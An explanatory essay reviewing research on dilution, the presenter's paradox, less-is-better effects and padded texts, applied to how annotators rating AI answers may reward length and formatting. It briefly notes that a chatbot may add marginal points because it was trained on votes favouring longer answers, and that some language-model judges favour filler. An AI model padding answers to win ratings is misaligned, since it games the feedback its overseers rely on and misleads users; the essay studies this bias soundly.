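Suppose three of the eight points in the longer pension answer settle the annotator's question. The other five, such as a reminder to give the pension provider a new address, are true but hardly matter. If she counts points or trusts length, those five will raise her rating of the answer. But they could lower it by making the three good points seem less impressive.

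Psychologists have described three effects in which more gets a lower rating than less. In the dilution effect, uninformative or weak material weakens the judgment that strong material would produce by itself. In the presenter's paradox, a presenter adds mildly good items to improve an offer, but an evaluator averages the items and values the offer less. The less-is-better effect doesn't require added material. It occurs when people who see only the worse of two options value it more than other people value the better one. For example, a small cup overflowing with ice cream can seem worth more than a larger, partly filled cup that contains more ice cream.

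### Irrelevant facts about a student

The standard demonstration of dilution comes from Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981). As Tetlock and Boettger (1989) recount in *Accountability*, people made strong predictions about a student's grades when they learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Their predictions became more moderate, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned facts that others had rated irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept.

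Tetlock and Boettger repeated this with 160 undergraduates, who predicted the grade point average of a student named Robert. They were told to predict the university's average, about 3.0, if the information seemed useless. Among students who answered anonymously, those who learned only how long Robert studied made predictions that were 0.58 from 3.0 on average. For those who also learned facts such as how often he played tennis, the average difference was 0.32. In a pretest, at least 80% of students had judged each of these extra facts worthless for predicting grades.

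The two averages come from only 20 students each. But the same students also estimated how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser, and irrelevant facts diluted those estimates too.

### One rule for "more is better" and for dilution

The usual explanation is the averaging model, which the psychologist Norman Anderson developed in the 1960s. It treats a judgment as a weighted average of a starting impression and everything the person then learns:

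$$J = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i}{w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i}$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting impression, $s_i$ is how favourable item $i$ is, and each $w$ is a weight. Suppose a reader starts at 5 out of 10 and gives the starting impression and every argument a weight of 1. One argument worth 9 raises her judgment to 7, and three such arguments raise it to 8. If the writer then adds three arguments worth 6, her judgment falls to 50/7, or about 7.1, although those three weaker arguments alone would have raised it from 5 to 5.75.

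A single rule therefore produces both "more is better" and dilution. If the items so far have a total weight of $W$, one more item with weight $w$ and value $s$ changes the judgment by

$$\Delta J = \frac{w}{W+w}\,(s-J)$$

An added item raises the judgment if it is better than the judgment so far and lowers it if it is worse. An irrelevant fact has a neutral value, 5 in this example, so it lowers a high judgment and raises a low one. It would not change the judgment if the reader gave it no weight.

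The involved students in Petty and Cacioppo's exam study also agreed less after nine weak arguments than after three, but they may have seen the weak arguments as evidence against the proposal. Averaging predicts that agreement would fall even if the added arguments slightly supported the proposal.

Averaging is a poor way to decide whether a claim is true, because even a weak independent reason to believe it should make a reader slightly more confident, however good the earlier reasons were. It is easier to defend as a way to judge how good an answer is. Weak points take time to read and can make the strong ones harder to find, so an answer that includes them may deserve a somewhat lower rating.

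### A free song and fifteen dollars for books

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012) tested whether people who put together an offer foresee this averaging. In each experiment, presenters chose whether to add a mildly good extra or, in the case of a fine, a mild extra penalty. Each evaluator saw and judged only one version.

| Main item | Possible addition | Evaluators' judgment without it | Evaluators' judgment with it | Presenters who included it |
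|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod Touch music player and cover | One free song | $242.19 | $176.71 | 11 of 12 |
| Hotel with a five-star pool | Three-star restaurant | $108.80 a night | $92.45 a night | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering | Two hours of community service | Severity 5.83 out of 7 | Severity 5.22 out of 7 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 scholarship | $15 for textbooks | Generosity 4.29 out of 7 | Generosity 3.34 out of 7 | 32 of 50 |

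The music player is the best-known example but the least precise. Only 42 people judged its value, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about $4 to $127 for the gap.

The hotel result may be reasonable. Someone who reads only about the pool could assume that the restaurant is just as good, and would correct that assumption on learning that it has three stars. This explanation doesn't work for the scholarship, since it is all money and $1,765 is more than $1,750. The extra $15 might make the donor look petty, which could explain the lower generosity rating, but students also said they would be less happy to receive the larger scholarship (5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.38).

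Weaver and colleagues argue that presenters think about each part of an offer, while evaluators form an impression of the whole. In a later experiment, they asked some evaluators to form a general impression of the scholarship and others to memorise its components. The $15 lowered ratings only in the first group. Only about 45 evaluators took part, so this is modest evidence. If the result holds for text, an annotator who assesses an answer point by point is likely to penalise it less for weak points than one who gives an overall impression.

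The paradox could also arise partly because presenters saw both versions of the offer, while evaluators saw only one. Presenters could therefore tell that one version contained everything in the other plus something extra. Krüger, Mata and Ihmels (2014) propose this kind of explanation in *The presenter's paradox revisited*, based on whether people judge options together or separately.

One experiment by Weaver and colleagues suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. They asked 102 people to imagine that they had directed a five-star film and a three-star film and were applying for a job as a film director. Everyone predicted how an employer would rate the five-star film alone and both films together. People who considered the five-star film first expected the second film to help, while those who considered the pair first expected it to hurt. The preprint gives one of the averages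 as 7.06 on a scale that ends at 7, so either the average or the description of the scale is wrong.

### Minor side effects in drug advertisements

The larger and more recent experiments on dilution concern negative information. American drug advertisements have to list common side effects as well as serious ones, so a warning about strokes may be followed by one about dry mouth. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) tested how this affects people's sense of danger. In six experiments with 3,059 Americans, some participants learned only about a drug's major side effects, and others learned about minor ones too. The table shows how severe they thought the side effects were, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the five main experiments.

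| Drug and format | People | Major side effects only | Major and minor side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 804 | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 400 | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 399 | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta, text of an advertisement | 452 | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Invented sleeping drug, short description | 400 | 5.85 | 5.52 |

The two versions of the Cymbalta advertisement differed only in three seconds of speech that mentioned nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Across all six experiments, the effect size was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37). The effect was small, but it appeared with different drugs and formats, and the samples were much larger than those in the earlier studies.

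A drug that can cause liver damage and headaches is no safer than one that can cause only liver damage. People may, however, have taken the question "how serious are the side effects" to be about the typical side effect, which is less serious when the list includes headaches. But participants in four of the experiments also rated the overall risk of using the drug, and those ratings fell too, from 5.60 to 5.29 for the invented drug.

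Sivanathan and Kakkar also say that listing the minor side effects makes drugs more attractive, but their evidence for this is weaker. They found no direct effect on attractiveness. Their claim rests on an indirect effect, in which the longer list lowered perceived severity and people who saw less severity liked the drug more. The second link is only a correlation, and people who like a drug for other reasons may also see its side effects as less severe.

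In the experiment with the invented drug, a third group read the full list with the major side effects in large, bold, red type. Their average severity rating was 5.84, almost the same as when the list contained only major side effects. The averaging model can explain this if the red type led people to give the minor side effects less weight. Putting the three points that matter in bold might similarly keep the longer pension answer from being rated lower.

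### Having to justify a judgment

Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant facts influenced students more when they expected to have to defend their conclusions. Half of the students expected to be interviewed on tape after the experiment about the kinds of information people use to form impressions. When these students knew only how long Robert studied, their predictions differed from the average grade by 0.62, much like those of the anonymous students. When they also had the irrelevant facts, the difference was only 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the anonymous students.

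When the extra facts were relevant and pointed the same way as the study hours, students who expected an interview made more extreme predictions than the anonymous students (0.78 from the average, compared with 0.67), so the interview had not simply made them cautious. They seem to have relied more on whatever they read, whether or not it was useful.

The averaging model gives a rough idea of how much more. If the irrelevant facts are neutral, their total weight relative to everything else is

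$$\frac{\text{difference without them}}{\text{difference with them}} - 1$$

This comes to about 0.8 for the anonymous students and 4.6 for those who expected an interview. Some students probably decided that the facts about tennis and the like were not neutral, since it is hard to believe that anyone gave them more than four times as much weight as study hours. One student thought it was a sign of emotional instability that Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months, and that this instability would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed that he was superficial.

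Accountability can reduce other errors. Tetlock had earlier found that it made people less prone to judge by first impressions. Asking the annotator to justify her vote could therefore help by making her read past a confident opening sentence, but it could also lead her to find significance in the reminder about the new address.

### The assumption that everything is relevant

Tetlock and Boettger also raised a serious objection to calling dilution a mistake, and Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger developed that objection in 1996. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people seldom mention irrelevant things in ordinary conversation. Students who read about Robert's tennis could therefore reasonably conclude that the researchers thought it mattered. Those who expected an interview had even more reason to think they were supposed to use it. On this view, the students interpreted the message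 sensibly, and the researchers broke the rules of conversation by including irrelevant details.

If the objection is right, dilution should disappear when people have reason to doubt that the information is relevant. Igou and Bless (2005) reported this result in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, an experiment on judgments of a product. But when Kemmelmeier (2007) reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, he found at most weak support for the conversational explanation and preferred one based on people's motives. *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) replied in defence of the original conclusion.

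The studies in *The dilution effect* presented the information as witness testimony in a legal case to minimise the influence of conversational rules, and dilution still occurred. The assumption of relevance may contribute to dilution but probably doesn't account for all of it.

Another explanation, which Peters and Rothbart propose in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, is that extra details change how well a person fits a category. A student who studies 31 hours a week fits most people's idea of a top student, and details that don't belong to that idea make him fit it less well. Details that do belong could leave the prediction unchanged or make it more extreme. If so, the effect of five extra points on the rating of an answer could depend on whether good answers usually contain such points. A remark about tax treaties might seem to belong in an answer about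 pensions even if no treaty applies.

The conversational objection is stronger for a letter from a pension adviser than for a chatbot's answer. If the adviser mentions the special rules for government pensions, her client can reasonably assume that they might apply to him. A chatbot may mention the same rules because its developer trained it on votes that favoured longer answers. A reader who makes the same assumption about the chatbot's extra points may give them too much weight.

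### Judging options separately or together

Hsee (1998) showed in *Less Is Better* that people can value the worse of two options more highly when each person sees only one. In his first experiment, 83 students imagined receiving a gift from a friend. Those who imagined a $45 scarf, from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, rated the friend's generosity at 5.63 out of 6. Those who imagined a $55 coat, from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500, rated it at 5.00.

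In later experiments, students said how much they would pay for a serving of ice cream or a set of dinnerware. Some saw only one serving or set (separate evaluation), and others saw two side by side (joint evaluation). The larger dinnerware set included all the pieces in the smaller one, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. The results below come from 69 students for the ice cream and 104 for the dinnerware.

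| Option | Price when judged separately | Price when judged together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| 40 pieces of dinnerware, 31 intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| 24 pieces of dinnerware, all intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |

Both preferences reversed when students could compare the options. The same reversal occurred in another ice cream experiment that used life-size drawings instead of stated amounts.

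Averaging could explain the dinnerware result, because the broken pieces would lower the average. It doesn't explain the ice cream result as easily, since each serving is a single item. Hsee's explanation, which covers both, is that people judging an option by itself rely on features that are easy to evaluate, even if other features matter more. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full. When the two servings are side by side, people can easily see which is larger. Hsee expected that someone in the ice cream trade, who knows what 8 ounces is worth, might prefer the larger serving even without a comparison.

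The students who judged only one option didn't know that a better one existed, so they weren't knowingly preferring less. An annotator who sees two answers together knows that one makes more points. If Hsee's explanation applies to text, the annotator should be less likely to mark down the longer answer for its weak points than someone who reads it alone. But five more points about pension tax may not be worth having, unlike seven more intact pieces of dinnerware, and seeing the answers side by side doesn't show the annotator which claims are true.

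Hsee thinks joint evaluation usually comes closer to the objective quality of the options, but separate evaluation often better predicts how people will experience the one they get. In his example, a novelist asks a critic to compare two versions of her book, and the critic may recommend the one that readers, who will see only one version, would have enjoyed less. Most people who ask a chatbot a question also see only one answer.

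## Experiments that lengthen a text without improving it

The dilution experiments added information, such as a minor side effect or a $15 allowance for books. To test whether people reward length itself, researchers need to add words without adding information.

Ratings of ordinary texts can't isolate the effect of length, because someone who writes more may also have more to say. Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, found that highly trained raters gave longer essays better marks than the writers' language proficiency would explain, but a measure of proficiency may not capture how much a writer has to say. When researchers pad a text, they know the added words don't improve it, so any rise in ratings is bias. Expecting ratings to stay the same is generous to the raters, because padding takes up the reader's time. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test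 of language models that grade other models' answers, treats an answer with repeated sentences added at the end as strictly worse than the original.

Cutting a text is a less informative test than padding it, because a judge that favours length and a judge that favours completeness will both prefer a full answer to a truncated one. Only the judge that favours length will prefer an answer padded with filler. *Judging the Judges* used both methods on five language models. Three of the models favoured the filler, while Claude slightly favoured the answer without it, and all four picked the full answer over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. These results may not hold for people, because Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length was one of the two features on which language models' preferences differed most from people's.

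Researchers also have to check that the padding adds no content and hasn't damaged the text. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six computer science graduate students compared 250 wordier answers with the originals, rating whether the new versions kept the facts and whether overall quality was comparable. Checking the facts is sensible, but the quality rating is partly circular, because readers who like long answers may not notice that one has got worse.

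### Padded peer reviews at a machine learning conference

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, ran a randomised trial of padding at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. They picked one review of each of ten submitted papers and wrote a longer version by hand. Padding increased the average length from 268 words to 755, with the originals roughly 200 to 300 words long and the padded versions roughly 600 to 850.

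The trial had 458 evaluators, who were reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of many papers) for other submissions. Each received a paper and, at random, either the original or the padded version of one review of it. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it met each of four criteria. The originals averaged 3.73 for overall quality, and the padded versions averaged 4.29.

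To test the difference, Goldberg and colleagues compared every score for a padded review with every score for the original of the same review:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in which the padded version scored higher} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If padding made no difference, $\tau$ would be about 0.5. The *p*-values come from shuffling the "long" and "short" labels 20,000 times and counting how often the shuffled labels produced a result as extreme as the real one.

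| Rating | Increase with padding | $\tau$ (95% confidence interval) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 7) | 0.56 | 0.64 (0.60 to 0.69) | < 0.0001 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 0.71 (0.66 to 0.76) | < 0.0001 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 0.60 (0.55 to 0.64) | 0.001 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 0.31 | 0.59 (0.54 to 0.64) | 0.001 |
| Shows adequate understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 (0.53 to 0.62) | 0.04 |

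The effect on all four criteria remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. Meta-reviewers, who see many reviews, gave padded reviews an extra 0.39 points, and ordinary reviewers gave them an extra 0.58. But there were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the two groups may not really differ.

Converted to a 100-point scale, the overall effect is about 1.9 points per 100 words of padding, which is large compared with how much reviews normally differ. In the rest of the study, Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model that splits each score into the quality of the review, the leniency of the evaluator and random variation. The standard deviation of quality in that model is about 0.76 points on the original scale, so an extra 0.56 points would lift an average review above roughly three-quarters of the others. But this quality estimate reflects only what evaluators tend to agree on, so if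 they all favour long reviews, it already includes some length bias.

The confidence intervals account for chance differences between evaluators but not between reviews. The study used only ten reviews, all padded by the same team, so the effect could be noticeably larger or smaller for other reviews.

### What the padding contained

The preprint, *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), includes two of the ten reviews in both original and padded form. Much of the padding introduces points without adding to them. In one criticism, the opening words "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." The padded summaries also contain most of the paper's own abstract, lightly reworded, and a new closing paragraph repeats the strengths and weaknesses.

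That closing paragraph also puts the reviewer's ratings into words, for example by calling the paper's soundness, contribution and presentation "all good". The original review already gave these ratings, but only as entries in a list at the end. The evaluation form explained "covers all the required aspects" partly as commenting adequately on soundness, presentation and contribution, and an evaluator could reasonably count a sentence about soundness, but not a rating in a list, as a comment. Some of the large increase for coverage may therefore reflect the wording of the form.

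The form may have affected the overall score too, since it gave "a short and dismissive review" as an example of a review that deserves the lowest score. The increase for constructive feedback is harder to justify, because the form's criterion was advice that authors could act on, and the padding in the two printed reviews adds none.

Preferring longer reviews may still be an acceptable rule at an ordinary conference. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which accepted articles that had received longer reviews were later cited more often. They also note that their own evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and whose scores had no consequences for anyone. The evaluators knew the field and had the paper in front of them, so they could have spotted the padding but had little reason to try.

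### Longer explanations of the same AI answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied people in a position closer to that of the annotator with the pension question. In the experiment on length, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, either multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or trivia, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When people in the multiple-choice experiments overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

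The researchers varied length through their instructions to the model. For a long explanation they didn't mention length, and for a short one they asked for as few words as possible. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, 24 to 34 for short ones, and 9 for the bare statement. The stated confidence varied independently of length, between sure, somewhat sure and not sure.

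Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and more confident after a short one than after a bare statement. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence as if they did not, and over 100 times as likely in the comparison of short explanations with bare statements. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence for a difference, and even a small difference can have a high Bayes factor.

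The model chose its answer before writing any explanation, and each question appeared about equally often with explanations of every length. Long explanations were therefore no more likely than short ones to accompany correct answers, and people's average confidence could have matched the model's accuracy for at most one length.

Extra reasoning could still have been useful if it had raised confidence in correct answers and lowered it in wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if the two did not differ as if they did.

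Neither figure could have been very high, because the model's stated confidence was unrelated to how likely it was to be right. When the researchers kept only the cases in which its wording happened to match its internal probability, the measure rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, so people could use an informative cue. The length of an answer gave no information about whether it was right.

This is weaker evidence about padding than the NeurIPS trial, because the long explanations contained more reasoning as well as more words, and sometimes made a different argument. In one printed example, the model had correctly answered a physics question with A and was told to say that it wasn't sure. The long explanation expresses doubt but still concludes that the answer is A, while the short one concludes that it is D. A reader would be more confident in A after reading the long explanation, mainly because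 of its conclusion rather than its length.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it compared answers with and without explanations. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation and no sources, people answered 78.2% of questions correctly when the model was right, but only 17.2% when it was wrong. Again, an explanation is more than padding, because it gives readers some grounds for being more confident.

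### Finding a wrong conclusion

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a medium length might be best for catching errors. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 items from a critical thinking test, each with ChatGPT's analysis and conclusion, and asked whether the response was correct. In seven of the responses, they had planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning. They divided the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into thirds by length.

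| Length | Wrong responses that people rejected (95% confidence interval) | Correct responses that people accepted (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13 to 42) | 72% (53 to 85) |
| Medium | 54% (36 to 71) | 81% (72 to 88) |
| Long | 31% (17 to 49) | 80% (54 to 93) |

The intervals for wrong responses overlap, but the larger problem is that the short, medium and long responses answered different questions. There were only seven wrong responses, an average of two or three per length, so one or two easily spotted errors among the medium ones could have produced the whole pattern. Differences between questions may also explain the results for short responses. People accepted about 75% of the wrong ones and 72% of the correct ones, so they did no better than chance at telling them apart. Some of the short items were probably hard, since brevity alone is unlikely to make a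 wrong conclusion as acceptable as a right one.

Each person judged all 15 items, but the statistical model also appears to allow for differences between questions and not between people, so the intervals may be too narrow. Friedman and colleagues suggest writing versions of 50, 100 and 150 words with the same information, which would fix the main problem if each question appeared at all three lengths.

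### Why padding might raise a rating

The evaluators at NeurIPS may have thought that a longer review had taken more work or covered more aspects of the paper. They may also have skimmed it and missed the repetition. Some may have found its judgments more convincing the second time, because repeated statements tend to seem truer.

Averaging can't explain the result, because neutral filler would pull a rating towards 4, the middle of the scale, and the padded reviews averaged 4.29. The evaluators must have given the filler some credit.

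The ratings on separate criteria suggest that padded answers are judged better because they seem to cover more, since padding raised the coverage rating more than twice as much as any other. A participant in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* also complained that one-sentence answers "felt incomplete". But the form's definition of coverage may have exaggerated the difference, and an evaluator impressed by the apparent effort might have raised every score.

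Steyvers and colleagues argue that people processed the explanations at a shallow level, much like skimming, and relied on simple cues such as length. Their data don't establish this, since someone who knows no physics couldn't tell whether an explanation of momentum is right even after reading every word. Skimming could explain why readers miss the repetition, but they must still have some reason to treat length as a good sign, such as taking it as evidence of effort or coverage.

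Asking people how they judged a text is unlikely to show which explanation is right, because they have only partial insight into their own judgments. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), 96% of participants said they had judged posts by their content, and only 26% said they had relied on length. Modified versions of the NeurIPS experiment would be more informative. The table shows what each explanation, on its own, predicts for the advantage of padded reviews.

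| Change to the trial | Effort | Apparent coverage | Skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell evaluators that every reviewer spent three hours | Smaller advantage | No change | No change |
| Put all the filler under one heading, without mentioning new aspects | No change | Smaller advantage | No change |
| Show the review one sentence at a time, at normal reading speed | No change | No change | Smaller advantage |

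Recording reading times would also help, because the padded reviews were 2.8 times as long as the originals, and evaluators who spent only slightly longer on them must have skipped a lot. Evaluators could also list the distinct criticisms in the review they read. If those who read the padded version listed no more criticisms but still rated its coverage higher, something other than overcounting the criticisms would have raised their ratings.

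The NeurIPS evaluators could not compare the two versions. Someone who saw both would probably notice that the longer one added nothing, and might prefer the shorter one. But in an ordinary preference vote, the two answers usually differ in content, so padding is harder to spot.

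## What the research predicts about people who rate AI answers

Few of the people in these experiments were rating AI answers. Most were students or shoppers. To predict from their behaviour that the annotator will lean towards long, formatted answers, one has to assume that:

1. Annotators often can't check the substance of an answer, or don't.
2. When they don't check it, visible features count for more.
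3. AI answers differ visibly in length and formatting, but seldom in spelling.
4. Seeing answers side by side favours the features that are easiest to compare.
5. Findings about students reading persuasive messages carry over to people paid to judge quality.

Together these predict only that annotators will rely on length and formatting, not that doing so is a bias.

### Whether annotators check the substance

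Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious or assertive, and others simple or complex in wording. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows how many answers each group thought contained a factual error, excluding refusals.

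| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple wording | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex wording | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowd workers found them less than a third as often in assertive answers. Complex wording did not significantly affect how many errors the crowd workers found.

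The researchers' percentages come from only about 60 answers per version, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The figures also make individual crowd workers look less observant than they were. About four people rated each answer and only the most common verdict counted, so an error that only one of them noticed went unrecorded. If each person independently spots 30% of errors, only about 22% get recorded. But this undercounting doesn't explain why assertive answers seemed the most accurate.

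These crowd workers were told to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but had little time to do it. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error.

More recent projects vary widely in how long a comparison takes. Annotators in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) needed about 40 seconds to compare a pair of code samples, but about ten minutes when they had to give reasons. The 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) averaged about five minutes per judgment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the questions were deliberately hard and the answers long, a simple choice took about seven minutes. The annotator's five minutes for the pension question is therefore not unusually short,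 but even seven would not be enough to learn the relevant law.

Pay varies just as much. The Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) and found a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly got tasks they had too little training for. A union survey may attract people with complaints, and data work includes much besides preference votes. By contrast, the recruiter Mercor told CBS News that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). Better-paid raters can still be short of time. One communications expert working for a leading AI lab told Bianet that the client had sharply cut the time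 per task and that she wasn't paid for tasks that ran over (*Humans in the machine*). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that there is still little direct evidence about the working conditions of preference raters in particular.

Annotators who don't check an answer against its source may be following instructions, since some employers don't ask for much checking. Google told people who graded its former chatbot Bard, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check," according to Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*. One example in Google's training documents concerned the dosage of a blood pressure drug. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, described OpenAI contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. These contractors flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's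 Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, which infers that other teams probably do.

The main objection to premise 1 is that raters without special expertise catch many errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated 100 pairs of similar answers and planted one to three factual errors in one answer of each pair. Three people judged every pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and chose the more accurate answer in 77% of the rest, so they chose the accurate answer in about 63% of all comparisons and the faulty one in about 19%. If raters were guessing whenever they missed the errors and still picked an answer, they noticed the errors in about 44% of all comparisons.

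That is well above chance, and the questions were factual ones that a web search could often settle. Premise 1 is therefore true of many annotators on many questions, but not of a tax lawyer who has an hour to check an answer about tax law.

### What counts when nobody checks

Premise 2 needs less psychology than it seems to. Let $P$ be the chance that a rater picks a particular answer, $\Delta q$ how much better it is than its rival, and $\Delta c$ how much longer. A standard model of choice is

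$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_q\,\Delta q + b_c\,\Delta c$$

Suppose an answer is one unit worse than its rival and one unit longer, and every rater gives length the same weight, $b_c = 0.5$. A rater who checks well, with $b_q = 2$, chooses the worse answer 18% of the time, compared with 12% if the lengths were equal. A rater who can hardly tell which answer is better, with $b_q = 0.2$, chooses it 57% of the time, compared with 45% if the lengths were equal. The extra length changes twice as many of the second rater's votes, even though both raters give it the same weight. According to the heuristic-systematic model, the second rater may also give length more weight, because she needs something to make her confident in her choice.

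People often make a judgment even when they have no basis for one, rather than calling a tie or tossing a coin. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, so averaging over more raters would not remove them. Their evidence concerns moral judgments, though, and doesn't show that length was one of the cues.

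Hosking and colleagues found more direct evidence that a general impression of an answer can affect judgments of its accuracy. As an attention check, they sometimes showed raters an answer a model had written for a different request. Raters rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factually accurate, despite instructions to judge accuracy regardless of the request. An answer that looks thorough might likewise receive a higher accuracy rating.

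Premise 2 also depends on what else a rater can see. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people verify AI answers against a document. Explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. Showing relevant passages from the document balanced speed and accuracy better on simple tasks. If the annotator could see the right paragraph of the statute beside the two answers, the answers' headings would probably matter less.

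### Which features differ between answers

Length and headings can sway a vote only if the two answers differ in them, which chatbot answers often do. Spelling differs less often. Even with models from 2023, Hosking and colleagues' raters marked only about 1% of answers as containing grammar or spelling mistakes.

Premise 3 is most likely to hold for pairs from different chatbots, as on public ranking sites. Two answers from the same model may look much alike. Findeis and colleagues got both answers in each pair from one model and describe them as similar in style and quality. Length and formatting would have less chance to affect votes on such pairs, though small differences could still add up over a large set of training data.

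Answers vary in assertiveness as well as in length and formatting. In the 2023 experiments, assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. A short, plain answer can still sound confident, so raters might prefer it to a longer one for its tone alone.

### Comparing answers side by side

An annotator can compare the lengths of two answers at a glance, but has to read both to compare their reasoning. Project Lily's raters compare four answers at a time, according to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete* (roughly, "Conversations with ChatGPT aren't secret"). That takes about twice as much reading as comparing two, but comparing the lengths takes hardly any more effort. Hsee's ice cream experiments also suggest that length is easier to judge side by side, since an amount that meant little by itself became easy to judge next to another.

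But a second answer also helps the annotator judge substance. The two pension answers contradict each other on whether tax is due, so she knows that at least one is wrong and what she needs to look up. Someone who saw only the longer answer might never suspect a problem.

Hosking and colleagues showed answers in pairs but had people score each answer separately, because earlier research had found that raters agree more with each other when they see several outputs. But agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, since raters who always chose the longer answer would agree perfectly. To test premise 4, researchers would have to show the same answers one at a time to some raters and in pairs to others, then compare how much length affects the scores. The overall argument doesn't depend on the result, because the NeurIPS evaluators favoured padded reviews without seeing two versions.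 Premise 4 mainly affects how large a bias the argument predicts.

### From students to paid raters

Premise 5 is the weakest because annotators rate answers under different conditions from the students in the classic experiments. Those students gave their own opinions on matters such as a new exam. Annotators are paid, given instructions and sometimes audited, and they have no stake in questions such as whether a stranger's pension is taxed.

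A rater with no stake in an answer could rely more on cues. In Petty and Cacioppo's exam study, it was the students whom the exam would not affect who went by the number of arguments. But such a rater also has no opinion to defend, so she should be more willing to accept a correct answer that she dislikes.

Judging quality is also a different task from forming an opinion, and the evidence is mixed on whether to expect less or more bias among annotators. Length didn't affect how Wood and colleagues' students rated the arguments, but padding did raise quality ratings in the NeurIPS trial.

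Instructions can weaken or strengthen a cue's effect on raters. Project Lily's guidelines steer ChatGPT away from emojis and "AI-speak", according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, so its raters should be less likely than ordinary users to reward them. Punto Informatico reports that these raters also pay extra attention to medical, legal and financial answers without sources, which can strengthen the effect of citations. A pension answer with eight citations would not draw that extra attention, even if none of the cited pages supported it.

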